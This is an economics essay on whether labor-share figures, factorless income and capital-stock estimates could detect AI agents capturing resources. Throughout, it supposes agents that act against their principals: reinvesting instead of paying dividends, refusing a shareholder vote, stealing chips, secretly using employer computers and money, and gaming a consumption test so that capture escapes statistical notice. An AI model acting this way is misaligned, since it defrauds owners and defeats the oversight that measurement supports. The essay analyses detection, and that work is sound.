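Productivity is the most disputed test. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likens the rise to that of 2009, when firms cut labor faster than output fell, rather than to that of the 1990s, when output accelerated. The tracker still rated labor productivity neutral in July.

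Even if every test were positive, the results would show only that AI had become a very large part of the economy. Nordhaus's model has no agents with goals of their own. People save a constant share of their income, and machines are ordinary capital used in production.

### Five premises

No economist appears to have set out in full the argument that national accounts would reveal capture. It seems to need these premises:

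1. Some AI agents seek resources for ends their principals did not choose.
2. The amounts become large compared with the economy.
3. Capture leaves a different pattern from ordinary profit-seeking.
4. National accounts record that pattern.
5. No rival cause explains the pattern equally well.

The theory of instrumental goals partly supports the first premise, at least for some agents some of the time. Korinek's model and Ely and Szentes's model show how the second could come true, and tests like Nordhaus's could help show whether it has. The fourth and fifth premises depend on the details of particular statistics, such as the labor share and the capital stock.

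The premise that capture leaves a distinctive pattern is more basic. If capture and ordinary investment produce the same transactions, more accurate accounts would not help distinguish them.

### Two economies with the same accounts

Two hypothetical countries each produce output worth 100 a year. In each, workers earn 60 and spend it all on consumption. Companies earn 40 in profit, pay no dividends, and invest all of it in more AI systems. Households own the companies, whose AI capital is worth 500 at the start of the year.

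| | Shareholders chose the reinvestment | Agents chose the reinvestment |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Profit | 40 | 40 |
| Human consumption | 60 | 60 |
| Reinvestment in AI | 40 | 40 |
| AI capital at the end of the year | 540 | 540 |
| Owners of the companies | Households | Households |

Companies in two hypothetical countries reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends. In one country, shareholders discussed the matter and decided to wait for larger profits later. In the other, AI agents run the companies and want more computing power for their own projects. The agents would keep reinvesting even if shareholders asked for dividends, but so far nobody has asked. The two countries' accounts are identical because national accounts record only what happened, not what would happen if the shareholders changed their minds.

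Korinek noticed something very similar in his own model. At the point on the frontier that is best for people, machines absorb just their upkeep and humans get everything else. The quantities are the same whether we interpret this as humans owning the machines or as the machines being, in Korinek's words, "emancipated but broke". His synopsis also separates property rights from who actually decides where resources go.

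The example makes the accounts identical by assumption, and real agents might buy a different mix of things from what shareholders would choose, such as more servers and less advertising. But human-run companies already differ widely in what they buy, and some spend heavily on AI. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* reports that the five largest US technology firms had capital expenditure of $380 billion in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. The paper explains this spending by the profits the firms expect, without reference to what AI systems want. An agent that bought a great deal of computing power for itself could go unnoticed among these buyers, even if it made no effort to hide.

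Share prices might show the difference between the two countries sooner. If investors in the second country realized that they would never see the money, they would pay much less than 540 for the companies. The accounts would record the drop, since they use market prices for shares where these are available. But investors would first have to work out what the agents were doing, so the accounts would only reflect what investors had already discovered. Investors also pay less for companies that they think are badly run, so a low price would not by itself be evidence of capture.

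The premise is strongest for unlawful taking because a theft, unlike ordinary investment, leaves somebody with less money and no purchase to explain it. But theft by an agent looks like theft by a human. Overbuying still looks like waste, an agent's company looks like a young technology firm, and economy-wide absorption looks like either of the two countries in the table.

### How long would owners wait?

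Defenders of the premise can reply that one year is too short. Shareholders put off consumption so that they or their heirs can consume more later, whereas agents with other goals might put it off forever. Over many years, the first country should turn some of its AI wealth into food, housing and holidays, and the second might not.

Total human consumption would be a better sign of capture than dividends. Under Warren Buffett, Berkshire Hathaway paid a dividend in 1967 and then none for more than fifty years, and its shareholders did very well. Any of them could sell shares to pay for a holiday. But if everyone in a closed economy tries to sell shares, there are no buyers, and people can consume more only if companies make more consumer goods and fewer machines.

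In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider a future in which autonomous AI systems absorb growing shares of output for purposes that do not serve human consumption. They ask how much of the systems' capital society should "harvest" each year. In a simple version of the problem, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 percent. This is advice about a tax rather than a prediction about shareholders, but similar reasoning suggests, as a rough standard, that moderately patient owners would consume about 4 percent of their total wealth each year.

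In the two countries, the AI capital of 500 earns 8 percent. At the same rate, wages of 60 a year forever are worth 60/0.08 = 750 today. Total wealth is then 1,250, and people would like to consume 4 percent of that a year, which is 50. They already consume 60, so they have no reason yet to want dividends. If companies keep reinvesting everything, the AI capital passes 750 after about five years, and from then on 4 percent of total wealth is more than 60. After 20 years without a dividend, the capital is worth about 2,330, and the owners would like to consume about 123 a year but are still getting 60.

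The result is very sensitive to how patient people are:

| Share of wealth owners want to consume each year | Years before they would want dividends |
|---|---|
| 4% | About 5 |
| 3% | About 12 |
| 2% | About 20 |

On these numbers, a delay of five years would be no evidence of capture, and a delay of ten years would be weak evidence. A delay well beyond 20 years would be hard to attribute to owners' patience. It would be stronger evidence if the return on new AI capital had meanwhile fallen below the rate at which people discount the future, because patient owners would then want to withdraw their money immediately.

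After twenty years, output in the example would be about 246, and about 186 of that, or three-quarters, would be reinvested in AI. If the second country's agents had been building up power with their computers, evidence that took this long to appear would probably come too late to be of much use.

The consumption test can also raise a false alarm or miss real capture. If a handful of billionaires own most of the AI companies, they may never want to consume 4 percent of their wealth a year, and may prefer influence or a bigger company. Consumption would then lag for decades even with humans fully in charge. An agent that understood the test could pay out enough to pass it. With a return of 8 percent, it could give the owners 4 percent of the capital every year and still double its holdings in about 18 years.

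A refused request would be faster and clearer evidence than any delay. If shareholders voted for a dividend and the agents running the company did not pay it, people could suspect a problem without waiting 20 years. The refusal would appear in the company's minutes and perhaps in court records, but the national accounts would record it only as another year of retained profits.

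## Labor's share of income and the income left over

The labor share is the part of output or income that people receive for their work. It is the obvious statistic to check for signs of AI agents, because it should fall if software takes over much of that work. It has already fallen far in the United States, and in 2026 it reached its lowest level on record.

### How the official US figure works

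The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a labor share for the nonfarm business sector every quarter. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) defines the labor share as the percentage of output that goes to workers as compensation, including benefits as well as wages.

The self-employed make this harder. A plumber who owns her business doesn't divide her earnings into pay for her work and a return on her van. BLS assumes that she earns as much per hour as employees in the same sector. The share is then

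$$s = \frac{w(H_e + H_p)}{P \cdot Y}$$

where w is employees' hourly compensation, H_e and H_p are the hours of employees and proprietors, P is the price of the sector's output and Y is the quantity. Total compensation divided by Y is the labor cost of one unit of output. The share is therefore unit labor cost divided by price, and it falls whenever prices rise faster than unit labor costs.

Labor's share of income was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The bureau had first estimated it at 52.9 percent before revising it. The share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and 63.9 percent at the start of 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

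Press reports often misdescribe the figure. Phillips calls it a share of national income, Crosby calls it a share of GDP, and CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* refers to "the nation's income". The figure covers only nonfarm business, which produced about 76 percent of GDP in 2025 and excludes farms, general government, non-profit institutions and owner-occupied housing. Nordqvist (2026), in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, correctly describes it as a share of the sector's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other producers and uses up in production.

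Employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income covers the whole economy, including government and housing, but counts nothing for the work of the self-employed. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that this share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of around 60 percent of GDP is higher, presumably in part because it allows for self-employment.

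The BLS figure fell by 0.8 points in the second quarter, from 53.7 to 52.9 percent on the first estimate, mostly because prices rose. Unit labor costs rose at an annual rate of 1.3 percent, while the price of the sector's output rose at 7.0 percent. Under the formula, three months at these rates lowers the share by about 1.4 percent of its value, from 53.7 to about 53.0, which is close to the published figure. A sudden replacement of workers by agents should have made output per hour jump, but it grew at an annual rate of only 1.4 percent, below the long-run average of 2.1 percent. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, describes that spring and summer's inflation as driven by oil. The United States produces a lot of oil, so some of the extra income probably went to oil companies.

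Preliminary data for the third quarter look different. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that unit labor costs fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent, so the labor share will have fallen again unless prices fell at least as fast. It is too early to make much of this, because preliminary figures can change. BLS revised the share for the first quarter of 2026 to 53.7 percent, from the 54.1 percent that Indeed Hiring Lab had reported using preliminary data. That revision was half as large as the fall in the following quarter.

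### Five labor shares for one country

A made-up country has a GDP of $1,000. Employees earn $500 and the self-employed earn $100. Housing brings in $110 in rent, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Companies have $290 left after paying their staff, but $30 of that is really pay for owners who work in their own firms. During the year, $120 of the companies' equipment and $20 of the housing wear out.

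| Measure | Labor income | Output or income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay as a share of GDP | $500 | $1,000 | 50.0% |
| Add $80 for the self-employed, at employees' hourly pay | $580 | $1,000 | 58.0% |
| Also subtract depreciation | $580 | $860 | 67.4% |
| Also leave out housing | $580 | $770 | 75.3% |
| Also count owners' pay booked as profit | $610 | $770 | 79.2% |

The labor share rises by 29 points across the rows, even though no one's income changes. The BLS method would give 65.2 percent if owners lived in all the houses, because it adds the self-employed and leaves out owner-occupied housing but does not subtract depreciation.

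The gaps between the measures matter mainly because they change over time. Suppose the working owners used to take their $30 as salary. The share in the second row was then 61 percent, and it has since fallen by three points because the same income is recorded differently. Economists have found real effects of this kind for each of the four choices in the table.

The economist Douglas Gollin found in *Getting Income Shares Right* (2002) that employees' pay ranged from about 5 percent to about 80 percent of GDP across countries, largely because people in poor countries are much more likely to work for themselves. He tried three adjustments: counting all self-employment income as labor income, dividing it between labor and capital in the same proportions as income in the rest of the economy, and counting the average employee's pay as each self-employed person's labor income. In the made-up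 country, these methods give labor shares of 60.0, 55.6 and 58.0 percent. With Gollin's adjustments, labor's share in most real countries was between 65 and 80 percent, so the huge differences between countries came mostly from how self-employment income was counted.

*The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributes about a third of the fall in the headline US labor share to the way the BLS estimates self-employed people's pay. If proprietors work long hours for little money, assuming they earn employees' hourly wages can give them more labor income than they earned in total. The calculated return on their vans and shops is then negative.

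Part of a company's gross profit must cover depreciation, the wearing out of its assets, and nobody can spend that part without running the company down. Servers wear out much faster than office buildings, so a company that moves its money from buildings to servers needs more gross profit to earn the same net profit. The gross labor share can therefore fall without making the owners any richer.

Matthew Rognlie's *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) measures capital's share of income after subtracting depreciation in seven large rich economies after the Second World War. This net share fell until the mid-1970s and then recovered. Over the whole period it rose moderately, and housing accounted for all of the rise. Capital income from housing rose from about 3 percent of total income in 1950 to nearly 10 percent. The long-run rise in capital's share therefore reflected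 rents and house prices rather than machines absorbing more income.

Owners' pay is recorded as profit largely because of US tax rules. In many American businesses, profits pass straight to the owners' personal tax returns, and owners can often save tax by taking profit instead of a salary. Smith, Yagan, Zidar and colleagues (2019), in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, found that the profits of such firms typically fall by about three-quarters after an owner retires or dies young, so most of the profit was a reward for the owner's work and contacts. In *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (2022), they attribute about a third of the fall in the US corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017 to the growth of these businesses. The BLS adjustment doesn't correct for this because it covers only unincorporated businesses.

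### How much of the fall is real?

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, makes the best-known case that the fall in labor's share is real and worldwide. It uses data from the corporate sector, which avoids most of the trouble with self-employment. Labor's share of corporate output fell by about five percentage points worldwide between 1975 and 2012, and it trended downward in 42 of the 59 countries with at least 15 years of data. Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute about half of the fall to cheaper investment goods, especially computers, which led firms to replace workers with equipment. This explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one. They estimate it at about 1.25, the value in Nordhaus's simulation. In *Capital Depreciation and Labor Shares Around the World* (2014), they find that labor's share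 also fell on average when depreciation is subtracted from output.

In *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* (2020), Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton dispute that labor's share fell worldwide. In several European countries, the corporate sector includes a lot of housing and many self-employed people who have incorporated. With these removed, the labor share still fell in the United States but was fairly stable in the large European economies. Europe has cheap computers too, so this is some evidence against cheap equipment as the main cause.

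The fall in the US labor share therefore looks real but smaller than the headline figure. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr took a similar view in a November 2026 speech. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), he said that changes in how income is assigned to labor and capital explain only part of the decline, and that it had sped up after the pandemic and been particularly steep over the past year.

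Barr listed three explanations from research for the fall in labor's share: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer and larger companies, and weaker bargaining power among workers. All have some support. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn, Katz and colleagues, 2020) found that most of the US fall came from sales moving to companies that already paid little of their income in wages, while the share barely fell at the typical company. *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (Stansbury and Summers, 2020) estimates that the extra pay workers get from unions, large employers and high-wage industries roughly halved as a share of corporate output between the early 1980s and the 2010s.

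Trade may also help explain the fall in labor's share. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found that labor's share fell most in the industries where competition from imports increased most. They estimate that this competition could account for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points by which employees' pay fell as a share of income over 25 years. Other economists attribute much of the fall to the way the accounts treat software and research as capital.

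These explanations overlap, and nobody has convincingly shown how much of the fall each one caused. All of them predate AI agents, so another fall of two or three percentage points would have several possible causes besides AI agents.

### Is a falling share a marker of AI agents?

The economist Joel Prakken thinks the labor share is still the right statistic to watch. In *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, July 2026), he calls a decline in the share "the surefire marker" of the adoption of AI agents. Agents are near-perfect substitutes for workers in certain occupations, so their arrival raises the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Agents are also quickly getting cheaper, and when that elasticity is above one, cheaper capital raises capital's share of income, as in Nordhaus's model.

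The standard formula behind this is

$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labor income}} = c\left(\frac{R}{w}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

where R is the cost of using a unit of capital for a year, w is the wage, σ is the elasticity and c is a constant. Suppose labor starts with 60 percent of income and the cost of capital then halves relative to wages. If σ is 1.25, labor's share falls to about 56 percent. If σ is 1, it stays at 60, and if σ is 0.8, it rises to about 63. So the marker depends on agents replacing workers rather than making them more useful. This seems a reasonable assumption for some jobs, but nobody knows how far it holds for the economy as a whole.

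Prakken's own data do not yet show the expected fall. His estimate of labor's share in private nonfarm business fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022, but it had not fallen further by early 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. His figures are higher than the BLS's because he subtracts taxes on production and imports from the denominator. Producers never receive this money, so it can't go to labor or capital.

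Excluding production taxes matters more than usual because customs duties have surged recently. In a sector with output of $100, of which $54 goes to workers and $9 to production taxes, the labor share is 54 percent with the taxes included and 59.3 percent without them. If the government adds $2 in duties and companies pass them on in full, output rises to $102. The labor share then falls to 52.9 percent with taxes included but stays at 59.3 percent without them. A tariff can therefore push the BLS figure to a record low by itself.

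Prakken suggests that early "agentic capital" in the dot-com era may explain the fall in labor's share between 2000 and 2022. This seems doubtful, because the software of those years could not plan or carry out a long task, and trade, concentration and tax paperwork are better-documented explanations. Labor's share is a weak marker of AI agents' activity, since it fell by eight points before they existed and then did not fall for three years while companies were starting to use them.

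Gregory Daco, the chief economist at EY-Parthenon, doubts that AI explains much of the decline so far. Roytburg reports Daco's view, from September, that the productivity gains behind the gap between pay and profits largely came before the AI boom, from a decade of ordinary automation, cost discipline and capital spending. Daco thinks AI has so far added more concentration among a few large firms. He expects the decline to continue and says labor's share could fall below 50 percent.

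Although Prakken and Daco disagree, both think AI could push labor's share down much further, and neither finds that it had done so by the time he wrote. Prakken's data stop at the first quarter of 2026, before the latest drop, so he may still prove right about the direction. But even a perfect marker of AI agents would not reveal whether they were gathering resources for themselves, because an obedient agent that replaces a bookkeeper lowers labor's share by exactly as much as one secretly pursuing its own ends.

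### What is left after wages

Income that does not go to labor is not all profit in the usual sense. Companies have to replace worn-out equipment and give investors enough to keep their money in the business. The usual formula for the normal return on capital covers both:

$$\text{normal return} = (r + \delta - g)K$$

K is the market value of the measured capital, r is the return investors could get on a similar investment elsewhere, δ is the rate at which the capital wears out, and g is the expected yearly rise in its price.

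The normal return varies widely between assets. Suppose investors require 6 percent. An office building that wears out by 2 percent a year and gains 2 percent in price has to bring in $6 a year for every $100 invested. A server that wears out by 25 percent a year and loses another 5 percent as newer models get cheaper has to bring in $36. Server owners who collect six times as much income per dollar as landlords may therefore be doing no better.

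Unexplained income, which some economists call factorless income, is whatever remains:

$$U = Y - W - (r + \delta - g)K$$

Here Y is output and W is labor compensation. The companies in the made-up country produce $790 and pay employees $500, which leaves $290. Suppose they own $1,500 of capital, which wears out by 8 percent a year and rises in price by 1 percent, and investors require a 6 percent return. The normal return is then 13 percent (6 plus 8 minus 1) of $1,500, or $195. That leaves $95 unexplained, or 12 percent of the companies' output.

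The $95 could be real profit, earned by companies that charge more than their costs because they have few competitors. It could also come from a mistake in the formula. If investors required about 12.3 percent, the normal return would be $290 and nothing would be left over. The same would happen if the companies owned about $730 of capital that statisticians had missed, though output would then also need revising, because spending on the missing capital would count as investment. Of the $95, $30 is owners' pay that the companies booked as profit.

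In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020), Simcha Barkai argues that the unexplained income is real profit. He studied US nonfinancial corporations from 1984 to 2014. Interest rates fell sharply over that period, and the return that investors required fell with them. Companies did not buy enough additional capital to offset this drop, so the normal return on capital fell as a share of output. Labor's share also fell, while the share of unexplained income rose by more than 12 percentage points. Barkai concludes that companies had raised their prices further above their costs.

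If Barkai is right, automation was not the main cause of the fall in labor's share over those years. Companies that replace workers with machines should spend a larger share of their income on machines, but by Barkai's figures they spent a smaller share. The same comparison would be a useful test for AI agents. If agents take over work in competitive markets, the normal return on servers and software should grow as a share of output, whereas unexplained income should grow if a few companies keep the gains.

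Karabarbounis and Neiman looked further back in *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2019), and the earlier decades make unexplained income much harder to interpret as profit. It was high in the 1960s and 1970s, low in the early 1980s and higher again afterward, though below its earlier level. If all of it is profit, American companies had more pricing power in the 1960s than in the 2010s, lost much of it by the early 1980s, and then regained part of it. This is possible, since American manufacturers faced little foreign competition in the 1960s. But the estimated profits also have a strong negative correlation with real interest rates, as one would expect if the formula used the wrong required return.

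Missing capital is also hard to accept as an explanation for the same decades. Karabarbounis and Neiman find that it could plausibly account for all the unexplained income in recent years. To do so in the 1960s, however, it would have had to be worth more than half of the capital stock, at a time when companies owned very little software.

They prefer the explanation that the true cost of capital differs from estimates based on bond yields. Companies might require a return well above the bond rate before they invest, for example because they worry about risk. This explanation gives steadier shares for labor and capital over the decades, but it doesn't explain why the gap between bond yields and the cost of capital changes. It seems to be the most plausible account of the long history, though it does not rule out a real increase in profits since the pandemic. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli,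 an economist at JPMorgan, who finds that the return on capital in nonfinancial corporations was still high by historical standards in early 2026, after a step up around the pandemic.

### Would captured income show up?

No published study appears to have tested whether the labor share or unexplained income can reveal resource capture, so this paragraph infers from the definitions. Captured income would most naturally appear in unexplained income as what economists call a rent, a payment beyond what is needed to keep a resource in use. Suppose an agent holds assets through a company that earns $100 a year after paying for electricity and other supplies, and $40 of that covers the normal return on its servers. The other $60 is a rent, and the national figures would include it in unexplained income regardless of who owned the company or how the owner spent the money.

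The agent might also spend the $60 on rented computing power for a project of its own. The rental would count as a running cost, so the company's value added would fall from $100 to $40. The $60 would become revenue for a cloud provider, to be shared among its workers, suppliers and shareholders. The agent's company would look like an ordinary business that just covers its costs.

This company has no employees, so its labor share is zero, and it lowers the average for nonfarm business very slightly. Autor and colleagues also found that, among human-run firms, companies with low labor shares took a larger part of total sales. An office with company-level data could list businesses with large sales and no payroll. Many would be holding companies or firms that hire all their workers through contractors, but the list would be a much better lead than the national average.

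Overbuying with an employer's money, by contrast, lowers unexplained income. Suppose agents at the country's companies order $50 of servers that add nothing to the companies' output. The servers count as capital, and at 36 percent the normal return on them is $18, so unexplained income the next year is $77 instead of $95. Anyone who expected capture to raise unexplained income would conclude that the problem was shrinking. Labor's share would hardly change, since the companies still pay the same wages and produce the same output.

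Illegal taking of resources mostly has little effect on either measure. Stolen money is not income from production, so the theft changes neither the labor share nor unexplained income. If an agent secretly runs its programs on a company's computers, the higher electricity bill reduces the company's value added, so the same wages make up a slightly larger share of it.

The labor share is most relevant to economy-wide absorption, but it measures who earns income, while absorption depends on what the income buys. On the island with the bakery and the workshop, labor received $60 of the $100 of output, and $80 of the output was bread. If machines take over most of the work and wages fall to $20, but the islanders still own all the shares and spend their dividends on bread, the labor share falls from 60 to 20 percent and people eat as well as before. If wages instead stay at $60 while the island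 switches to $50 of bread and $50 of computers, absorption more than doubles with no change in the labor share.

Something like the second situation could occur during a building boom. Construction workers earn wages for building data centers, even if nothing in the finished buildings will serve consumers. Roytburg reports that data centers were keeping US construction and manufacturing busy in 2026 while other sectors slowed. Many of the servers come from abroad, and net imports of large computers are running at about $450 billion a year. Buying an imported server leaves GDP unchanged, because its price is added as investment and subtracted as an import. The wages of the workers who built it count toward another country's labor share. The US share would change only once the server began to earn income for its owner.

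The labor share is more useful alongside household consumption. If labor's share falls while consumption keeps pace with output, people are still getting the income through dividends, share sales or government payments. If consumption also falls behind output, patient owners may be putting off spending, and the question is again how long they would choose to wait.

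## Counting machines, models and intangible capital

Estimates of unexplained income depend on how much capital companies have. Statisticians estimate that capital from records of what companies have bought rather than by counting machines, so an agent gathering machines would affect the estimate only if it affected those records.

### Estimating a capital stock

The standard technique is the perpetual inventory method. Statisticians take last year's stock, add this year's investment and subtract depreciation:

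$$K_t = K_{t-1} + I_t - D_t$$

K is the value of the stock, I is investment and D is depreciation. Statisticians also revalue old assets when prices change, but the example below leaves this out. The investment figures come largely from business surveys and trade data. The depreciation figures depend on assumptions about how quickly each type of asset wears out or becomes obsolete.

BLS says that it and BEA both build their capital stocks from BEA's investment estimates, with different assumptions. They have little choice but to work from investment, because companies usually own the machines they use. A bakery that owns its oven pays no rent on it, so no market data exist on how much capital companies use or what it would cost to rent.

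Suppose a company buys AI chips for $60 million, $120 million and $240 million at the start of three successive years. Statisticians write off each purchase in equal yearly amounts over either three or six years.

| | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought in year 3 | $240 million | $240 million |
| Depreciation in year 3 | $140 million | $70 million |
| Net addition to the stock in year 3 | $100 million | $170 million |
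| Stock at the end of year 3 | $200 million | $310 million |

The chips are the same in both columns, but assuming a six-year life makes the stock 55 percent larger and the company look more profitable. If investors require a 6 percent return on the year-end stock, the company has to earn $152 million in year 3 to cover depreciation and that return under the three-year assumption, but only about $89 million under the six-year one. If it earned $152 million, it would therefore have no unexplained income under the three-year assumption and about $63 million under the six-year one.

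Nobody knows yet how long a service life to assume for AI chips. Amazon and Meta both had their own maintenance records, but in early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta raised the assumed life of some of its own to five and a half.

The choice of lifetime also affects how much of economy-wide absorption would appear to be upkeep and how much growth. In the example, $240 million goes into chips in year 3 whatever lifetime is chosen. Most of that counts as replacing chips that are wearing out if chips last three years, but as growth if they last six.

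### Machines that change jobs

Statisticians who use this method assume that an asset stays where its buyer put it and keeps working until the end of its assumed life. They can correct for some exceptions, such as sales of used equipment, if they have the data, but they have no data on what a company's chips are computing. If an agent moves a tenth of the chips from the company's weather forecasts to a project of its own, the purchases and the assumed lifetime don't change, so the estimated stock doesn't either. BLS's productivity statistics would not show the change, because BLS assumes that the services companies get from each type of asset are proportional to the stock.

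National accounts can keep counting even machines that have disappeared. In BEA's *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets* (2025), one line covers changes in private business equipment not caused by investment, ordinary depreciation or price changes. The entry was zero in 2020, $9.3 billion in 2021, $5.2 billion in 2022, zero in 2023 and $2.5 billion in 2024. Thieves presumably stole some equipment in all five years, including the two with zero entries. The other three years had Hurricanes Ida, Ian and Helene, so the line probably covers only disasters large enough for BEA to estimate separately. By comparison, BEA put the total stock of private business structures, equipment and intellectual property at $35.9 trillion in 2024.

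If an agent stole a few thousand chips, the theft would be very unlikely to appear in the national accounts. The chips would remain in the estimated capital stock and depreciate on schedule, as if they were still in the victim's data center.

### Software, data and trained models

Much of what an AI company owns is not machines but software, data and research, which economists call intangible capital. Statisticians have only gradually come to treat spending on it as investment. According to OECD's *Handbook on Deriving Capital Measures of Intellectual Property Products* (2010), the 1993 edition of the SNA began counting many software purchases as investment, and the 2008 edition added research and development (R&D). SNA 2025 adds data.

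The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the new standard, defines a data asset as information that someone has recorded, organized and stored digitally and that brings an economic benefit when used in production. Statisticians value data that a company produces for itself at what it cost to produce. Data that will be useful for less than a year should count as a current cost, like electricity, but companies often can't separate it from longer-lived data. In that case, statisticians may count all the data as an asset and assume a short life.

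The new standard encourages but does not require countries to report AI separately from other software, and the figures are hard to get. For European Union countries, OECD's *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (2025) multiplies each type of spending in the national accounts by a coefficient for how much of it involves AI. The coefficients come from patents, academic programs and workforce statistics. This method can show roughly how large AI investment is, but if agents suddenly began buying more for themselves, the coefficients would not change until somebody revised them.

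A lab that trains a model for its own use produces an asset. Suppose the lab spends $30 million on staff, $50 million on rented computing power and $20 million on collecting and labeling text. Leaving aside any markup for profit, statisticians should record $100 million of investment. In *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts, the committee of international agencies that manages the SNA, recommends keeping the cost of the training data out of the model's value, because statisticians might otherwise count it twice. They would then value the model at $80 million and the data at $20 million.

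The draft chapter allows an exception for a database that the lab built solely to make one AI model and can't use again. The model's value may then include the cost of the database, which brings it to the full $100 million. If the lab sells the model instead, the price will probably cover the data too. So the same model can have different values in the accounts, depending on who made it and whether the data has other uses.

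Neither value is a good guide to what the model can do. A model that cost $80 million is recorded at $80 million whether it proves useless or earns billions. Under the United Nations draft, statisticians should record no investment when AI software learns from experience, since the cost is likely to be small. They may assume a longer life for the software instead. So an agent could become much more capable through use without adding to recorded investment.

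Recording in-house AI development as investment raises a company's recorded profits, which matters in the debate about labor's share of income. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a telecommunications company that builds its own AI customer-service program. BEA would record $50 of investment in R&D, $50 in software, and $100 of operating surplus for the company. That surplus counts as income to capital, even though no customer has paid for the program.

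BEA estimates R&D investment mainly from surveys in which companies report their spending. For software that companies write for themselves, BEA starts from the wages of programmers and similar staff. If an agent used its employer's money to rent computing power and trained a new model for its own purposes, no programmer would work on the model and nobody would enter it in the R&D budget. Both estimates would therefore probably miss the model, and the accounts would show only the rental, as a current cost.

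Counting data as an asset will visibly change the US figures. In *Toward Economics Statistics On*, José Bayoán Santiago Calderón of BEA estimates that including data that companies produce for themselves raises measured economic growth by 0.07 percentage points a year from 2002 to 2024. Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026) find that this accounting change raises the measured contribution of IT-related capital to GDP growth by about a third, without any additional machines or software.

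### Investment that the accounts leave out

Economists disagree about how far this reclassification should go. In *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (2009), Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel count spending as investment if it gives up consumption now in order to have more later. By that standard, a company invests when it redesigns its warehouses or trains its staff, just as it does when it buys a forklift. They divide intangible investment into three groups: software and databases, research and design, and "economic competencies", which include brands, training and ways of organizing a firm.

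The US accounts at the time excluded most intangible capital. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel estimated that, as of 2003, they left out about $800 billion of investment a year and more than $3 trillion of capital. With these amounts included, measured output per worker grew faster, and more capital per worker became the main reason for its growth. The adjusted figures also showed a significant fall in labor's share of income over the previous 50 years.

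The principle is persuasive, but some of the estimates rest on rough assumptions. Companies don't sell their own reorganizations, so there is no market price for them. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel instead assumed that executives spend a fifth of their time improving how their companies are organized, and also assumed how quickly those improvements lose value. Under this method, a reorganization that fails adds as much capital as an equally expensive one that succeeds.

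Official statisticians have accepted part of the list but still exclude organizational improvements and staff training. *Background document to the report of the Intersecretariat Working Group* (2024) names data and marketing assets, such as brands, as the two new types of asset that could noticeably change GDP. Channels TV's *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level* (2026) reports figures from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, showing that intangible investment grew by 5.5 percent a year in real terms between 2020 and 2025, compared with 3.2 percent for tangible investment.

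Statisticians now count software, R&D and artistic originals as investment. In *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng examine about 90 years of US data and recalculate labor's share as if the accounts had never treated them that way. The downward trend disappears, and they conclude that the treatment of intellectual property explains the whole of the measured fall.

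For example, suppose a small company has sales of $100 and pays $60 in wages, including $10 to programmers who write software for the company's own use. If national accounts treat the software as a current cost, output is $100 and labor's share is 60 percent. If they treat it as an investment, output is $110, because the company has also produced $10 of software, and labor's share is 54.5 percent. Now suppose the company moves some staff into programming, so that programmers get $20 of the same $60, while sales stay at $100. With software counted as investment, output rises to $120 and labor's share falls to 50 percent, even though total wages haven't changed.

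Koh and colleagues object to the convention that the whole value of the new software goes to capital, as the $100 did in the telecommunications example. Some of the eventual income may go to the people who wrote the software, for instance if they accepted lower wages in exchange for shares.

One reply is that the fall can be real even if it comes from a change in definitions. If software is capital, and companies now have much more of it, then a larger part of output really belongs to the owners of capital, and the old accounts were wrong because they left it out. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how much of the income from software should count as pay.

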